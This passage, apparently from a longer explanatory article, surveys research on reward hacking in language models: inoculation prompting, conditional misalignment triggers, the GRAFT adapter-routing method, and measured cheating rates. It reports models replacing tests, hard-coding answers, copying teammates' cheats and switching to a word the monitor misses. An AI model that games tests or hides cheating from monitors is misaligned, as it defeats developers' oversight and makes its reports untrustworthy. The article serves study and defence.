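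Another variant, recontextualisation, has the model write answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains it on them under a prompt that permits misbehaviour. This should avoid producing more cheating in the first place.

### Misbehaviour that returns with familiar prompts

The weak point of inoculation is that it links the bad behaviour to a kind of prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) showed that models can pass standard safety questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training data.

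They first demonstrated this with a different remedy, diluting bad training examples with good ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, as were 31.2% of GPT-4.1's.

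The trigger can be an ordinary topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Further training on as many as 10,000 good examples did not remove the problem from models trained on insecure code.

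After inoculation prompting, the inoculation instruction triggered misbehaviour, as did harmless instructions of a similar form and even some with the opposite meaning. The effect shrank but didn't disappear when a model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on fixed examples, so the size of the effect in reinforcement learning remains uncertain. They still think inoculation could be useful, because it often removes misbehaviour under ordinary prompts and makes it less frequent when a trigger is present.

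Africa and Holmes's programming experiment shows how strong such a trigger can be. When a user typed the inoculation instruction or something close to it, the rate of hard-coded answers went from 4.9% back up to 75.6%. Before fine-tuning, the same instructions produced hard-coded answers only 31.5% of the time.

Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the English instruction with an invented token that users can't type. They taught the model what the token meant, then used it as the whole inoculation prompt and removed it before deployment. This reduced the 75.6% figure to 29.7%, slightly below the original model's level. On a second model, however, the figure fell only from 80.1% to 73.7%. The method also failed to prevent flattery and harassment. They conclude that it hides the behaviour among inputs that users can hardly reach, rather than removing it.

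Anthropic has nevertheless used inoculation prompting in production. Africa and Holmes cite the company's risk reports, which describe using the method in some high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Cheating in parameters that developers can delete

Hochberg reports that OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag an answer, because a penalty might teach the model to hide misbehavior. Cheating therefore still earns reward. GRAFT, which Ward and colleagues published in October 2026, also leaves the reward unchanged but uses a monitor to control where in the network learning happens. It builds on a technique that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024).

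Ward and colleagues freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons, the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to each layer.

1. The model answers a batch of problems with both adapters switched on, and the grader rewards the answers as usual.
2. The monitor flags the answers in which it detects cheating.
3. Unflagged answers update both adapters.
4. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
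5. In the same training step, the model practises other tasks that offer no way to cheat, with only the retain adapter switched on.
6. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

If $\ell_\tau$ is the training loss on answer $\tau$ and $N$ is the number of answers in the batch, the two updates follow the gradients

$$g_{\text{retain}}=\frac1N\nabla_{\theta_R}\Big[\sum_{\text{unflagged}}\ell_\tau+\sum_{\text{other tasks}}\ell_\tau\Big],$$

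$$g_{\text{forget}}=\frac1N\nabla_{\theta_F}\Big[\sum_{\text{unflagged}}\ell_\tau+2\sum_{\text{flagged}}\ell_\tau\Big],$$

where $\theta_R$ and $\theta_F$ are the parameters of the two adapters.

GRAFT also changes GRPO's comparison with the group average by leaving flagged answers out of the average. Suppose a group contains one flagged cheat and one honest success, each worth 1 point, and two failures worth 0. With all four answers included, the average is 0.5, and the three unflagged answers score 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 relative to it. These add up to −0.5, so the retain adapter would learn from scores that are skewed downward. Without the cheat, the average is one third, and the unflagged answers score 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, which add up to zero.

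The main experiment used the number puzzle. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that it must use each number once, or by solving an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every case of replacing the test but none of the other cheats.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| No countermeasure | Most |
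| Penalty for flagged answers | About 26%, by removing the rule |
| Same adapters, but no use of the monitor | About 22% |
| GRAFT, before deleting the forget adapter | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after deleting it | Almost none |

With a penalty, the monitor flagged nothing by the end, so a developer could easily have concluded that the model was honest. Training with GRAFT also raised the model's solve rate by about 16 percentage points on a version of the puzzle with no opportunity to cheat, about as much as the best alternatives did. Ward and colleagues ran GRAFT eight times and the other methods three times each.

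It is less obvious why deleting the forget adapter should stop cheats that the monitor never caught, since those updated both adapters. In the number puzzle, the first kind of cheat still earned full reward, so training seems to have given the model no incentive to find other kinds. The forget adapter may also learn something general about cheating. Undetected cheats would then already be likely with that adapter switched on, so they would teach the retain adapter little. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this second explanation is weak.

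They also trained a tiny model with 135 million parameters on six artificial tasks. In one, it answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor caught every word except "indeed". When penalised for what the monitor caught, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently. GRAFT, using a partial penalty instead of the separate tasks in step 5, avoided this kind of outcome in all six tasks. Without step 5 or a substitute, performance on the real task fell to nearly zero in two of the six.

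A larger test used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, learned from recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of the attempts contained cheating, and GRAFT had labels for only a fifth of those. Ward and colleagues then explicitly asked the models to cheat on 99 new tasks. The model trained with GRAFT never cheated, while one trained only on honest attempts cheated on roughly 30% of the tasks. Both solved about the same share honestly. Without the request to cheat, GRAFT had little advantage, since most methods cheated on less than about 5% of the tasks. Each method had only one training run, and zero out of 99 is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 4%.

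### What GRAFT costs

GRAFT's main weakness is that developers can lose some useful learning when they delete the forget adapter, because unflagged honest answers update both adapters. The model may also start cheating on every problem, leaving no honest answers to learn from.

Africa and Holmes had similar trouble when they tried GRAFT on their programming examples. On two of three models, it cut hard-coding to 2.3% and 4.7%, slightly lower than inoculation prompting did. But those models wrote correct code only 32.3% and 49.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% and 60.3% after inoculation. On the third model, training failed and almost none of the code was correct. These are fine-tuning results, so they don't contradict the success on the number puzzle, but they suggest that the method needs careful adjustment for each model.

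Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties fail, so their comparison doesn't show how often that happens in practice. Their reinforcement learning experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters and tested single answers, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident worked over many steps. The monitors were simple rules with known blind spots, not language models. Developers can also combine the approaches by using a trusted monitor for penalties and a weaker one for routing.

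### How often current models cheat

Measured cheating rates for frontier models vary greatly with the situation. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 44 model versions coding tasks in which a test contradicted the written instructions, and the agents cheated 64.4% of the time. The researchers created this conflict deliberately and put the agents under pressure, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary use. Later versions were more likely to tell the user about the faulty test, and Claude Opus 5 did so in every report.

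Much of this cheating may come from uncertainty about what the user wants most. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), five of seven models broke the written rules to pass the test, cheating in 88% of comparable episodes. The two Claude models followed the rules. When the researchers added one sentence stating whether the test or the rules had priority, none of the models cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. Adding a clear instruction takes far less work than any of the three training remedies, but it only works for conflicts someone has foreseen.

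Agents that work together can pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejection gave only limited protection, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems, at a rate of 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record. None of the experiments on penalties, inoculation or GRAFT tested agents that could copy one another.

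*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The security company Gray Swan has started a public tracker that compares models on reward hacking, and *Reward-Hacking* (2026), a German news report about the tracker, points to large differences between developers.

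### Better goals, or closer attention to the grader

When a model cheats less often, it may have come to care more about the intended task, or it may have learned that graders now punish cheating. In the second case it is a reward seeker, a model that aims at whatever produces its reward, and it might cheat again wherever it doesn't expect to be checked. Some models reason this way. In examples OpenAI published, a model speculated about which keywords the scoring might look for and chose its answer to "maximize final reward".

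In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) explains the method. The researchers take copies of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They fine-tune each copy on invented documents that say its grader favours one thing and another authority, such as the user or the law, favours something else. Then they measure which one the copy follows. If later copies follow the grader more often than earlier ones, the training has made the model more of a reward seeker.

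The method could reveal a reward seeker that behaves perfectly in every test, because it doesn't depend on catching the model cheating. But it assumes that the copies believe the documents. Jose and Stastny's experiment is a reason for caution, since their model endorsed what it had read but didn't generalise from it as expected.

The result also may not hold for every model. vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind, to become a reward seeker. The replication was also a course project, so it could have missed a small effect. Most companies don't publish intermediate versions of their strongest models, so outsiders can't run the same comparison on the models whose cheating rates have fallen.
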